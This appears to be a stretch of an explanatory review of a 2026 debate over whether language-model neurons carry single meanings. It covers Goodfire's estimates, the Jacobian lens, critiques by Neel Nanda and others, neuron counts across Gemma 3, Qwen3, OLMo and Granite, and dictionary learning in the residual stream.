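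They interpreted this vector with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates how a small change at one layer would alter the model's final output after passing through the layers in between. The simpler "logit lens" skips those layers and assumes that a concept has the same direction at the earlier layer as at the end.

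One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by the inputs that activate it, the neuron looks polysemantic. An automatic description of when it is active doesn't mention John.

A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. This isn't an estimate of how many neurons are polysemantic in the usual sense, because the "John" neuron counts as making a single contribution even though its activation doesn't distinguish passwords from scripture. The lens also measures effects on the words a model produces, so it may miss contributions that matter mainly to computations in later layers.

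Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent related concepts. A fact can therefore be a pattern across neurons even if each neuron is interpretable on its own.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests practical uses of neurons. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

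### How much counts as one job

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. For example, one can trace a path from "iy" to the whole phrase for the "do it yourself" neuron, but a path with enough steps can connect almost any two things.

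Cammarata concedes part of this in a note to his estimate. The share of poles with one job depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as "one thing". A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. He considers the exact score unimportant and cares more about why things share a neuron. But the argument against superposition depends on those things being related, which is also a judgement. A control could use a method that Arora and colleagues applied to word vectors. One would mix the strongest examples of two randomly chosen neurons, present them as a single neuron, and count how often the judge still finds one main job. That would show how many of the 90 per cent might be false positives.

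The headline figures also count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1.7 per cent | GPT-2 XL neurons with a good automatic description, in 2023 |
| About 70 per cent | GPT-2 XL neurons with one main meaning, in a new sample of 500 |
| About 90 per cent | Qwen3-32B poles with one main job |
| About 1 per cent or less | Sampled cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once |

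The 70 per cent figure comes from Cammarata's own recheck, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The model is the same as in 2023, so the rise from 1.7 per cent must come from better tools and a different standard. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the debate on his blog, thezvi, likewise warns that 1.7 and 90 per cent are not comparable. Counting poles instead of neurons also affects the comparison, because a neuron whose two poles had unrelated functions would count as two successes.

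Nanda has a further worry, which would remain even if every neuron had one clear meaning. According to the Hindustan Times, he doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a dangerous plan when it is active together with one for socks. Replying to both Goodfire pieces in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers wanted interpretability largely to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour. Average loss on ordinary text is poor evidence about such behaviour.

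According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers currently understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the top models.

Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, has a commercial interest in networks turning out to be readable. But that interest doesn't favour neurons in particular, because the company had earlier built tools on learned dictionaries, and its *understanding and steering llama 3* called sparse autoencoders the most successful interpreter models so far. Anthropic, which published the fellows' study, sells language models and had done much of the best-known work on autoencoders.

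### Larger models use more neurons per token

Goodfire's trimming result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied a similar test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent.

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose steeply. The same happened in all four families of dense models, which, unlike mixture-of-experts models, have no experts.

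| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These counts don't show that the neurons are polysemantic. A larger model might use more neurons because each has a narrower meaning, as Cammarata expects. The budget is also somewhat stricter for larger models, since 2.9 per cent of a lower loss is smaller. Even so, a person can't read an explanation of one prediction that lists 286,000 active neurons, however clear each entry is.

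inneratom-ai also recounted Goodfire's figure. The model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire left it untouched. Once the shared expert counts too, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12 per cent for the same loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. A neuron that sees only tokens of one kind will look selective, and sorting the tokens by k-means clustering instead produced nearly the same effect. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Their study, like Goodfire's, is self-published, and their test of the 90 per cent claim is still to come.

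### The hidden layer and the residual stream

If neurons are the right units, the hidden layer of an MLP needs no dictionary learning. In the sparse model, x is the list of neuron activations, A is the identity matrix, and the code s equals x. Treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features only adds the negative of each axis to the dictionary. The mutual coherence of the neuron axes is zero, no encoder can miss an atom, and two researchers studying the same network will always have the same dictionary.

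The neuron basis, treated as a dictionary, reproduces any activation perfectly whether or not neurons mean anything, so reconstruction provides no evidence for it. Evidence for neurons as units must come from how sparse their activations are and what each neuron does. A direct test would be to learn a square dictionary for the hidden layer and see whether its atoms align with the neuron axes. A learned dictionary could still help explain polysemantic neurons and facts spread over many neurons, because its atoms can be combinations of neurons.

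The residual stream, by contrast, has no neurons, and so no nonlinearity of its own to make its coordinates special. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, and that only the last layers have to align with the output vocabulary. In practice, the layers seem to use more similar directions than this requires. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This makes it more plausible that a single dictionary could serve several layers, but it doesn't show what the dictionary's atoms are.

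The neurons' output vectors are given exactly by the weights and form an overcomplete dictionary, but too many neurons are active at once for sparse coding to recover their activations from the residual stream. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers with 21,504 neurons each, and its residual stream has 5,376 dimensions. At 286,000 active neurons per token, an average layer has about 4,600. By the threshold from the synthetic tests, 2k ln(m/k), recovering even one layer's code from its output would take roughly 14,200 dimensions. By the end of the network, the stream contains the summed contributions of all 286,000 neurons, far more than its number of dimensions, as well as those of the attention layers.

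An outside observer can record which neurons were active, but a later layer receives only the sum of their outputs, so what it reads from the stream must be coarser than the list of active neurons. If that content is a sparse sum of directions, the studies of neurons do not identify those directions. The autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet addressed this problem, but the doubts about identifiability apply to them too. Neurons do offer a new kind of evidence, because each neuron's g and u are directions that the network is known to read. Researchers could check whether the atoms of a residual-stream dictionary line up with these directions, although attention also reads from the stream and has no neurons to inspect.
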